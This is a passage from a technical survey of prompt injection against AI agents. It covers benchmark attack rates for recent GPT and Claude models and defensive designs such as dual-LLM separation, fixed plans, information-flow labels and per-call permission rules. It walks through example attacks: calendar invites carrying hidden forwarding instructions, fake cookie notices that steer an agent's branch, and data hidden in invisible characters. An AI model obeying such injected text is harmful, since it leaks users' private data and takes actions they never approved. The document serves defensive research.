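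The training made the attacks it covered much less likely to succeed. In environments that OpenAI had held back from training, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injection attempts. One family of direct attacks, which imitates the model's own chain of reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce Sol's normal abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

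GPT-5.6 Sol did less well against attacks written by people. On a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections, Anthropic measured a 20.0% chance of a successful attack on Sol within 15 attempts, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, about sixty times the rate for GPT-Red's direct injections. This ratio is not a reliable measure of how well the training carries over, because the two tests differ in the kind of injection as well as in the attacker, and Anthropic is a competitor. But the similar scores for the two models suggest that the gains against GPT-Red did not extend far to these attacks.

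### The results for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the most detailed figures on the subject of any laboratory publication discussed here. The table shows the model's results with extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before acting. Only the last row includes added safeguards.

| Test | Attacker | What the rate counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
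| Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | Fixed attacks by competition participants | Success with 1 attempt | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Same | Same | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade, optimised on earlier models | Successful attempts; scenarios broken within 200 | 7.03%; 23 | 0.56%; 13 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Shade, optimised on the test cases | Successful attempts; scenarios broken within 200 | 7.14%; 7 | 0.54%; 1 |
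| Browser, 129 scenarios | Professional red-teamers | Successful attempts; scenarios broken within 10 | 31.5%; 81 | 3.70%; 11 |
| Browser with auto mode | Same | Same | 0.08%; 1 | 0%; 0 |

Gray Swan built its benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. It contains 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Attacks on Muse Spark, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so the set-up did not obviously favour Claude.

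The result in each row has a different weakness. The Gray Swan attacks are static. In the coding test, Anthropic ran Shade on Opus 5 after it had learned from earlier models, so the figure may understate what an attacker could do after practising on Opus 5 itself. Only about one attempt in 180 succeeded in that test, but the successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios. In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

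In the coding test, the success rate of attempts against Opus 5 fell from 0.56% to 0.18% with the probes on, and the number of broken scenarios fell from 13 to 4. For Claude Mythos 5, the success rate barely changed, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. A filter is very unlikely to have created new weaknesses, so that increase is probably due to variation between runs.

### Zero successes in the browser

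The browser test attracted the most attention because no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on, in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. If each scenario counts as one trial, the result is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic calls the test adaptive, but it describes environments that already contain the attacks and does not report whether anyone revised the attacks to get past auto mode.

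When Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, the safeguards then in use reduced successful attempts from 31.5% to 0.5% with extended thinking, and to zero in all 129 environments without it, according to VentureBeat. Two months later, Anthropic reported one success in 1,290 attempts for the same model without extended thinking, this time with auto mode. That rate is still very low, and the difference from zero may well be due to chance.

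The underlying models vary much more. Without safeguards, extended thinking made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in the browser (31.5%, against 17.8% without it) and less vulnerable in coding (7.03%, against 17.44%). The browser rate rose from 5.9% for Mythos Preview to 29.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. The cheaper Sonnet 5, at 0.93%, did better than Opus 5. So a developer can't assume that a newer or more capable model will resist injection better in a particular application. Anthropic's own browser products always run with at least the probes, so their users don't face these rates, but a developer who builds an agent on the bare model might.

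### Better with web pages, worse with pasted text

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in its system card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), which drew on text extracted from the card, found no figure for the size of this regression.

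The combination makes sense if the model has learned to rely on roles, because text pasted into a user message gets the same authority as the user's own instructions. When someone pastes a job application and asks for a summary, nothing in the message's structure marks where the request ends and the application begins. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* advises developers to mark pasted text in user messages, which is a form of spotlighting.

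Cheaper models have also become better at ignoring injected instructions. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in October, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). Haiku is meant for quick, repetitive work, which could include sorting emails from strangers.

### How far the practical risk has fallen

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the optimistic view in its title. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who was more excited by the model's resistance to injection than by any of its other scores.

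Recent results suggest that models are getting harder to attack. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a test of 14 scenarios, 78.6% would be 11. Five months later, the same kind of attacker succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually have a harder time than its testers, because they don't know how the target application works and each additional attempt risks detection. An attacker who needs hundreds of emails to get one result may well prefer to deceive a person.

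The other reading is that these figures describe only the attacks tested and don't limit how often a new one could succeed. OpenAI itself said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The security expert Bruce Schneier accepts parts of both views. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he considers prevention impossible in the general case but sees much better blocking in specific cases. A commenter there objected that the impossibility may apply only to current designs, which read a single undifferentiated stream of tokens. Pant and colleagues' theorem has much the same restriction.

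GPT-Red is probably the best evidence for caution in interpreting attack success rates. Human attackers had broken 13% of the scenarios with GPT-5.1, but GPT-Red, a stronger attacker, broke about six times as many. The Gray Swan figures for Opus 5 also come from human attacks. Nobody outside OpenAI has GPT-Red, and training it took as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs, but the computing power needed for such training tends to fall. Anthropic was still setting up its public bug bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card, so the Opus 5 results do not yet include outsiders attacking the model directly.

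The optimistic reading seems right for an ordinary user facing mass attacks that reuse known tricks, at least with the most resistant models. It is much less certain for someone whose mailbox is worth weeks of a skilled attacker's time. If an attacker sent one email to 10,000 assistants and all of them read it, a success rate of 0.2% would still give about 20 successes, and 3.1% would give about 310. A lower success rate also doesn't reduce the damage from each success, which depends on what the assistant does. Wrongly archiving 20 newsletters would be a nuisance, but forwarding 20 contracts could be a serious breach.

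## Design patterns that fix the agent's actions in advance

A developer can limit that damage without making the model better at recognising attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent must then have no way to call a tool that could leak data or make a damaging change. Its output must also be safe to pass on, which rules out links that leak data, as in EchoLeak, and text that could mislead another agent.

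They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can follow this rule reliably, so they describe six patterns for agents with a narrower job.

### Six patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model reads the user's request and picks an action from a list the developer wrote beforehand, sometimes filling in a blank. A shop's chatbot might only be able to show a link to the customer's last order, the password settings or the payment settings. A hostile user can only pick something the developer already considered safe. The model never sees what an action returns, so text in tool results can't influence it, but it also can't read, summarise or compare those results. A mail-and-calendar assistant of this kind could open today's calendar but couldn't say what was in it.

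In plan-then-execute, the model writes a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and the software then runs those calls in order. The model can use the results to fill in later arguments, but it can't add, drop or reorder calls. An attacker can therefore still influence the arguments, and some harmless-looking tools are dangerous with the wrong ones. For example, if a file assistant has planned a search and a move, an injection could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. The pattern also fails on tasks where the result of one call determines which tool to call next.

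The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model call that has no tools and returns something small, such as a yes or no. Ordinary code then combines the answers, or another model does so after the software has checked that they contain no instructions. For example, if the user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, a separate call decides whether each file is an invoice. Malicious instructions in a file can make the model count that file as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by writing a real invoice, but they can't change how the assistant classifies any other file. The drawback is that no model reads two documents together at this stage, so none can detect that two invoices bill for the same work.

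Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as $ADDRESS. The privileged model can pass a name to a tool without seeing the value, and the software inserts the value when the call runs. An attacker can still corrupt any value the quarantined model produces. The privileged model also can't choose actions based on what emails contain, so it can't, for example, answer the urgent ones first.

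Code-then-execute takes this further by having the model write a complete program before the software fetches any data. The program can call a quarantined model to process text. Because it can contain loops and conditions, it can handle a request to email everyone the user is meeting today, however many people there are. An attacker can influence the values in the program and, through them, which prewritten branch runs. The program fails if something happens that it doesn't provide for. CaMeL, a system built on this pattern, also tracks where each value came from.

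Context-minimization deals mainly with injections in the user's own prompt. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and hides a demand for a large discount in the question. The model turns the question into a database query for current offers, and the software deletes the question from the context before the model writes its reply. The customer can still influence the query, but the reply can't reflect anything in the question that the query left out.

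### The schedule email under two patterns

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to John Doe, and a stranger's invitation has added an appointment to the calendar. The appointment's description contains instructions to forward a confidential thread to an outside address and to tell John that the 3 p.m. client meeting is cancelled.

Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to calling `list_events` and `send_message`, with John's address filled in and the body left empty. Nothing in the calendar can change the address, because the user supplied it, and the plan contains no call that would forward the thread. But the model writes the body after reading the calendar, so it may well write that the client meeting is off.

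The dual LLM pattern leads to much the same result. The privileged model works through the following steps one at a time, whereas a code-then-execute agent would write them all down first:

```
events = list_events(today)
body = quarantined_model("write this up as a schedule", events)
send_message("john.doe@company.com", body)
```

The privileged model can refer to `body` but has no access to its contents. The quarantined model writes `body` after reading the stranger's text, so if John also uses an assistant, the email could carry an injection to that assistant too.

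The quarantined model can leak only what the software has given it, in this case the day's appointments. In plan-then-execute, the model that writes the email body may have the whole conversation in its context. This matters most when the user is replying to the attacker, because fixing the recipient then offers no protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hidden instruction in the attacker's email could make the assistant search for more private information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters. An attacker could also manipulate a recipient's address if it is taken from an old email.

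A developer could partly fix this problem by having ordinary code print each appointment's time and title. The client meeting would then stay on the list, and John would see the stranger's appointment as one entry among the others, though he might still believe the false entry.

### Ten applications and what still gets through

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications. They analyze the designs on paper and report no measured attack rates. The table lists the main protective designs for each application and the influence an attacker still has.

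| Application | Design | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| File assistant | Map-reduce or dual LLM | Get a hostile file moved or copied to the wrong place |
| Database assistant | Plan-then-execute, with a sandbox for generated code | Mislead the model through the user's prompt, or extract data through the analysis it returns |
| Email and calendar assistant | Plan-then-execute, code-then-execute or dual LLM | Alter an email's text, hide private data in it or pass an injection to a colleague; in some tasks, alter the recipients |
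| Customer-service chatbot | Action-selector, with context-minimization for replies | Trigger a different request from the approved list |
| Booking assistant | Dual LLM or code-then-execute | Nothing named, though a hotel's description could presumably raise its own rating |
| Product recommender | Map-reduce | Write a review that credits its own product with every good quality |
| CV screening | Map-reduce for ranking, dual LLM for summaries | Raise the attacker's own ranking or invent years of experience |
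| Medication leaflet chatbot | Context-minimization | Make the model leave out relevant passages, such as who should not take the drug |
| Medical diagnosis chatbot | Context-minimization | Distort the summary of symptoms, unless it has a fixed format |
| Programming assistant | Dual LLM with a strict format | Use an injection that survives conversion into a formal description |

In the file assistant, the recommender and the CV ranking, attackers gain little from an injection that they couldn't get by lying. For example, a candidate can invent years of experience without knowing anything about language models. Attackers gain more from an injection in the email assistant, because it produces free text that other people read and act on.

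*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) turns a similar comparison into a formal test for data leaks. The test compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent passes if an injection reveals only what the attacker could have learned from the reference agent. Suppose an assistant sends the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. The assistant passes if an injection such as "send your calendar" reveals only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed, but it fails if an injection can also extract a password reset code.

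Dongol gave a computer-checked proof that any fixed plan passes if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted data, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their exact timing. If the software withdraws the tools any later, an injected call can run first.

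This is close to the rule that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose. It would prevent the assistant from sending the schedule email at all, because the assistant must first read a calendar that strangers can write to. The test doesn't measure that loss, because the reference agent loses the same tools. Dongol points out that software that refused every call would also pass the test.

### Leaving no room for free text

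The last two applications in the table use a strict output schema, which defines the fields a model may return and the values each may contain. The diagnosis chatbot passes a patient's symptoms to a database or a doctor and then explains the result to the patient. Deleting the patient's message before the chatbot writes its explanation helps, but the model's summary of the symptoms remains in the context and could repeat an injected instruction. If the summary must be a form with no free-text fields, it can't contain that instruction.

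The programming assistant needs documentation to use other people's code, but that documentation could contain an injection. A quarantined model therefore reads it and returns only a formal description of the available functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. As a result, the assistant never receives the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. The chatbot probably loses less useful information, provided that the form has a field for every relevant symptom.

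*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) measures this drawback using three agents, each built with and without a restriction on what the quarantined model can return. Under the restriction, the model may return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The design also limits the length of any list the model returns, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a sentence.

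| Agent | Tasks completed, unrestricted | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks that worked, unrestricted | Attacks that worked, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meeting scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent needs only two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for its relevance and one for how strongly it supports the product. The agent uses the median of each score, so a single hostile review has little effect. The scheduling agent receives a list of time slots. Both tasks lose almost no useful information because the part of the text they need fits into the schema.

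For a bug report, the restricted agent receives the type of bug from a fixed list, the files and line numbers that look suspicious, and the apparent role of each passage of code. Another model explores a clean copy of the code and proposes three repair plans. A judge that has read the report picks one, but may return only its number. The agent fixed about a third fewer bugs under this design, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of ordinary language in real bug reports. The schema also took considerable testing to get right.

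The zeros follow from the design, so they reflect the definition of an attack more than the strength of the attacks, which used one fixed text per agent. Someone who posts many false reviews can still mislead the shopping agent without an injection. The scheduling agent also saves a free-text description of the meeting in the user's calendar. Its privileged model never reads that text, but an assistant with weaker safeguards might read it later.

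### The OpenClaw experiment

A format offers this protection only if it has no free-text field. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested a format with such a field, both alone and combined with splitting the tools between two agents. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for building agents. Their attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public Microsoft challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages.

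Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the challenge and ran them against a single agent based on GPT-5-mini. Only 649 of them (2.83%) succeeded. They then used those 649 to compare defences.

Two agents had separate tools. The first received the emails, and its only tool stored a summary. The second could send mail but saw only the summary. The summary had to be in JSON, a standard way of writing data as named fields, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.

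| Defence | Successful attacks out of 649 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSON format, one agent | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, no JSON format | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

Dividing the tools clearly accounted for most of the protection. An agent without a tool for sending mail can't send any, however persuasive the email it reads. The JSON format alone helped much less, particularly against attacks meant to make the assistant send out budget figures, 28.3% of which still succeeded.

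The experiment doesn't show that the format added any protection beyond dividing the tools between two agents. By the rule of three, zero successful attacks in 649 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.46%, which is higher than the 0.31% for two agents alone.

The test used a fixed set of attacks that nobody had adapted to the new defences. In the full version, injected content got into 63.7% of the summaries. The second agent didn't act on it in this test, but an attacker who knew about the summaries could write instructions that still made sense inside one. This makes the arrangement weaker than a true dual LLM pattern, in which the agent that sends mail reads no free text from outsiders.

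The choice of attacks may also make every defence look somewhat better than it is. Each of the 649 attacks had succeeded once against the single agent, and some may have done so by luck, as some did in the competition by Dziemian and colleagues. Cheng and Tsao don't report a separate rerun of the undefended agent, so it is unknown how many attacks would have failed a second time without any defence. They also don't report how well the two-agent version completed its users' tasks.

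### Programs written before the agent looks

Two other projects did measure how useful an agent remains if it has to plan its actions in advance. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, a web agent that writes and tests a Python program before it contacts the live website. Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks on an online shop, its administration pages, a forum and a code-hosting site. An ordinary agent with a browser and the same programming interfaces completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%.

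Chow and colleagues suggest that the more restricted agent did better because models are good at writing code, and because an agent that must choose between a browser and a programming interface at every step has more chances to go wrong. With GPT-5.6 Luna, however, the ordinary agent with both a browser and a programming interface did better on the shop and its administration pages. The researchers also had to prepare a documented interface for each site by hand, whereas a browser agent can work on any site. Baya cost about twice as much per task as the ordinary agent with the same interfaces and took nearly four times as long, at 327 seconds.

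An earlier version of Baya was close to plan-then-execute because it wrote a structured list of steps instead of a program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, switching to programs raised the average success rate across the four sites from 66.9% to 82.4%. The gain was largest on the shopping sites, where tasks often require sorting and filtering long lists of results.

None of the 84 attacks in the security test influenced Baya's actions with any of three models. With ordinary agents, an injection affected the agent's behaviour at some point in 16.2% of cases with the programming interfaces and 25.5% without, but the attacks reached their final goal in only one of the twelve combinations of ordinary agent, model and site. In the utility test, only 11 of 627 programs called a language model while running, so a hostile page had no model to influence in the other 616.

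Planning ahead is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they don't know what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write a branch for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. On a set of 109 tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, this design succeeded on 28% at the first attempt and on 57% at least once in five attempts.

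Results improve with more attempts because the model is non-deterministic and writes a different plan each time. Plans for the same task had an average similarity of only 0.044, on a scale where 1 means identical. Fixing a plan in advance therefore prevents the agent from changing course during a run but doesn't make two runs alike. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) uses this variation by fusing plans. Standard planning had solved 55 tasks only on a later attempt, and the fused plan solved 27 of them on the first.

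Attackers can also exploit prewritten branches by influencing which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the model that reads the screen reported a cookie notice. The plan had a branch for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's website, even though it ran only actions that the planner had written. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but some attacks got past both.

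### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A fixed plan can fail even when no attacker is involved. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) gives the example of debugging, where nobody can know which files an agent will need to open until it has seen the error. Even a missing software package can stop a plan that doesn't allow for it.

Common tests contain few tasks in which the plan has to change. Xiang and colleagues report that 6 of 97 AgentDojo tasks require a new plan or new permissions. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no such tasks in WebArena, the source of Baya's tasks. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a design can cope when the plan has to change.

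Some requests specify the action but not its details. If the user writes "Pay the bill in the email", a planner that hasn't read the email can confirm that the user wants to pay something, but it can't check the amount or the account, as *PlanGuard* (2026) acknowledges. A dual LLM or a program can carry out such a request, but the email may supply false values.

Other plans need to change only when something goes wrong. Baya may rewrite a failed program up to three times, using error messages that must not contain any content from the website. In *Kaer* (2026), a design for several cooperating agents, an agent that fails chooses its report from a fixed set of templates, so the planner receives no free text from it.

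*Trident* (2026) goes further and lets the planner change course after every answer. It extends the dual LLM pattern with a third model that writes permission rules. The planner asks the quarantined model questions with a limited set of answers, and the software counts how much information the answers could carry. A yes or no counts as 1 bit, and a choice among three known suppliers as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as a failed call, the number of different courses of action among which an attacker can choose is at most

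2^(β + σ)

if everything else stays the same, including the random draws. One yes-or-no answer and one choice among three suppliers allow 2 × 3 = 6 courses. Real tasks need far more. A typical run in the project's own test used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, depending on the model, and 19 bits already allow more than 500,000 courses. The researchers set the budgets too high to have any effect in the main experiment, so its results reflect the other protections: keeping free text from the planner, the permission rules and the user's approval.

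That test, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on untrusted content. In one, the user asks the agent to do whatever a caterer's email requests. *Trident* completed 54% to 74% of the runs under attack, depending on the model. CaMeL completed fewer than 10%, although no attack succeeded against it. CaMeL's fixed program only partly explains its low completion rate. Of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, its data rules refused a harmless call in 574, and the quarantined model failed to extract a value in another 377.

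No attack on Trident in ReplanInject succeeded when the user rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's action. When the software approved every request, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, and the strongest attack tailored to the design succeeded 10.0% of the time.

The dual LLM pattern can accommodate a changing plan if the planner receives answers from a fixed set. Code-then-execute can do so if someone can foresee the possible branches, while an action-selector or a simple list of steps can't adapt at all. Trident also did worse as the content determined more of the plan. On the 18 tasks where the content determined which actions to take, it completed only 22% to 41% of the runs under attack.

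Three ReplanInject tasks tell the agent to do what an email says. With automatic approval, 14% to 28% of attacks on these tasks succeeded. As with the to-do list, the attacker's instruction looks like one that the user asked the agent to follow.

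## Permission rules and data labels enforced outside the model

A fixed plan limits which tools an agent calls, but an attacker can still influence the values passed to them. Ordinary software can check those values just before each call takes effect. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises developers to assume that anything an agent can do at a user's request can also happen through a model's mistake or a prompt injection. A check outside the model covers both cases because it doesn't depend on why the model proposed the call.

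In computer security, a reference monitor is software that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which required the monitor to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to verify.

In a mail assistant, a monitor that checks the recipient of every `send_message` call can still fail any of these requirements. It isn't always invoked if data can leave by another route, as it did in EchoLeak. It isn't tamper-proof if the agent can edit the file that contains the rules. And nobody can fully verify it if it relies on a language model to judge whether an email looks safe, because an injection might mislead that model too. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, addresses the last problem with a small core that checks every call. Properties of this core have been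 proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

### Labels for trust and readers

An address that the user typed and the same address copied from a stranger's email are identical text. To treat them differently, the software must label each piece of data and keep the label attached as the data moves, a technique called information-flow control. An integrity label records whether the data can be trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how to apply this technique to agents.

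Suppose a label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is its level of trust. A value made from two others gets the label

(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Data combined from two sources is only as trustworthy as the less trusted source, and only people who may read both sources may read it. Adding data can therefore make a label stricter but never looser.

The monitor then applies two rules. It allows a call with consequences only if the decision to make the call and any arguments the policy specifies are trusted. It allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data.

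Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to John Doe. The user's own appointments are trusted, and the user, John and a colleague called Mary may read them. A stranger's invitation is untrusted, and those three people and the stranger may read it. Only the user and Mary may read a confidential email thread. The schedule combines the appointments with the invitation, so it is untrusted and only the user, John and Mary may read it. The table shows what happens if the policy requires the decision to send and the address to be trusted but allows untrusted text in the body.

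| Attempted email | Source of the decision and address | Who may read the body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule to John | The user | The user, John, Mary | Sent |
| Confidential thread to the stranger | The invitation | The user, Mary | Blocked by both rules |
| Schedule with part of the confidential thread, to John | The user | The user, Mary | Blocked by the reader rule |
| Schedule with a false appointment, to John | The user | The user, John, Mary | Sent |

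A policy that also required a trusted body would stop the false appointment in the last row, but it would stop the ordinary schedule too, because the schedule contains the stranger's invitation.

The first row also holds only if the decision to send the email is still trusted after the assistant has read the calendar. In an ordinary agent it isn't. The software can't determine which parts of the context influenced a call, so everything the model writes after reading the invitation counts as untrusted. The CaMeL and FIDES systems solve this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both as versions of the dual LLM pattern.

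### CaMeL and FIDES

In CaMeL, a model writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. When the program calls `send_message`, the interpreter checks the tags on the address and body against the tool's policy.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, which excludes attacks that only change the text a user reads. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so its main drawback on these tasks was the extra computation.

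FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data, the software puts the trusted parts into the context and stores the untrusted parts in variables. The model normally works with only the variables' names, as in other dual LLM designs. It can also read a variable's contents, but the context then becomes untrusted, and the monitor blocks later calls that require a trusted context.

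Some tasks need only a little information from the untrusted text. If the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the main model needs a yes or no on whether the emails contain a request. FIDES can label a value as a yes or no, and a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free text. The quarantined model then extracts the date and the participants, which go into the calendar without the main model reading them. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main experiments because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

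In those experiments, with GPT-4o and the policy checks off, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, but hiding data in variables let the agent complete a larger share of tasks when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
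| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse in the travel environment because the policy allowed most calls there anyway, and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and excluded them, which brought the count to zero. Some were calls that the monitor had blocked, some were messages that the policy allowed, and some were changes to text that didn't redirect the agent. The researchers also used their knowledge of the attacks to label the data, marking a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, whereas the developer of a real mail assistant has no such list of attacks.

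### Progent's rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach, checking only the name and arguments of each tool call without tracking where data came from. A rule might allow `send_message` if the recipient is John Doe's address, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an error message and can continue with the rest of the task.

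Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them. It writes the first set from the user's request alone, before any untrusted data arrives, and may propose changes after each tool result. These changes are risky because the model has by then read text that an attacker may have written. Progent therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change is a narrowing when

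A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, does the comparison. Narrowings take effect at once, while expansions need approval.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user on Slack, so the model that writes the policy proposes an expansion to allow the tools for reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes a narrowing to allow posts to that name only. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Even if this instruction deceives the model into proposing to allow `send_email`, that change would be an expansion,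 and the approver can refuse it. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes were expansions.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another set of simulated attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests imitated a careless user by automatically approving every policy expansion, so the low rates reflect the rules that the model wrote, not a user's refusals. When the first policy stayed unchanged throughout the AgentDojo tasks, the rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, it was zero.

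*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent to loosen its rules when it updates them. The solver detects any loosening, but this helps only if the approver sometimes rejects it. Using a model also brings back non-determinism, because the same request may lead to a different policy on another run, even though the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same call under the same policy.

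Developers can add Progent to an existing agent without changing the agent's code by running it as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers. Calls to tools built into the agent bypass the proxy, so the monitor isn't always invoked in this setup. Adding Progent inside the agent's code lets it check those calls too.

### Tracing an action back to its causes

Rules about tool names and arguments offer little protection if the attacker wants the agent to call a tool that the task also requires. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The bill contains a hidden instruction to send the same amount to a second account as a "service charge". Any list of permitted tools has to include `send_money`, and the user hasn't said which account to pay.

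ARGUS records the run as a graph. Each request, tool result and action is a node, and the links show what text the model had received when it chose each action. As new text arrives, ARGUS marks passages as benign or anomalous. Before an action that changes anything, it traces the action's arguments back to the passages that support them. It allows the action only if the benign passages are enough to justify it and the action stays within limits drawn from the user's request.

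Weng and colleagues built a test of 320 attacks in which the user's request leaves some details open and the injected text fits the task. ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, completed 87.5% of tasks when there was no attack, and used 24% more tokens. The same team built both the defence and the test, but it also reports that ARGUS withstood an attacker who knew the design. A model extracts the limits from the request as sentences in ordinary language, so ARGUS is further from a small, verifiable monitor than Progent or FIDES. This makes its protection less certain but lets it handle requests that a fixed rule can't.

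A monitor can also leave an agent stuck, because labels only become stricter during a run. After reading one untrusted web page, an assistant may be unable to send anything for the rest of the task. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent approved ways to continue. When the monitor refuses a call, it lists what would make the call acceptable, such as completing a missing step, passing the data through an approved cleaning program, or getting permission for that one call. The agent can also start a temporary copy of itself to read the web page. The copy returns values in a fixed format without free text, and the software then discards what the copy read.

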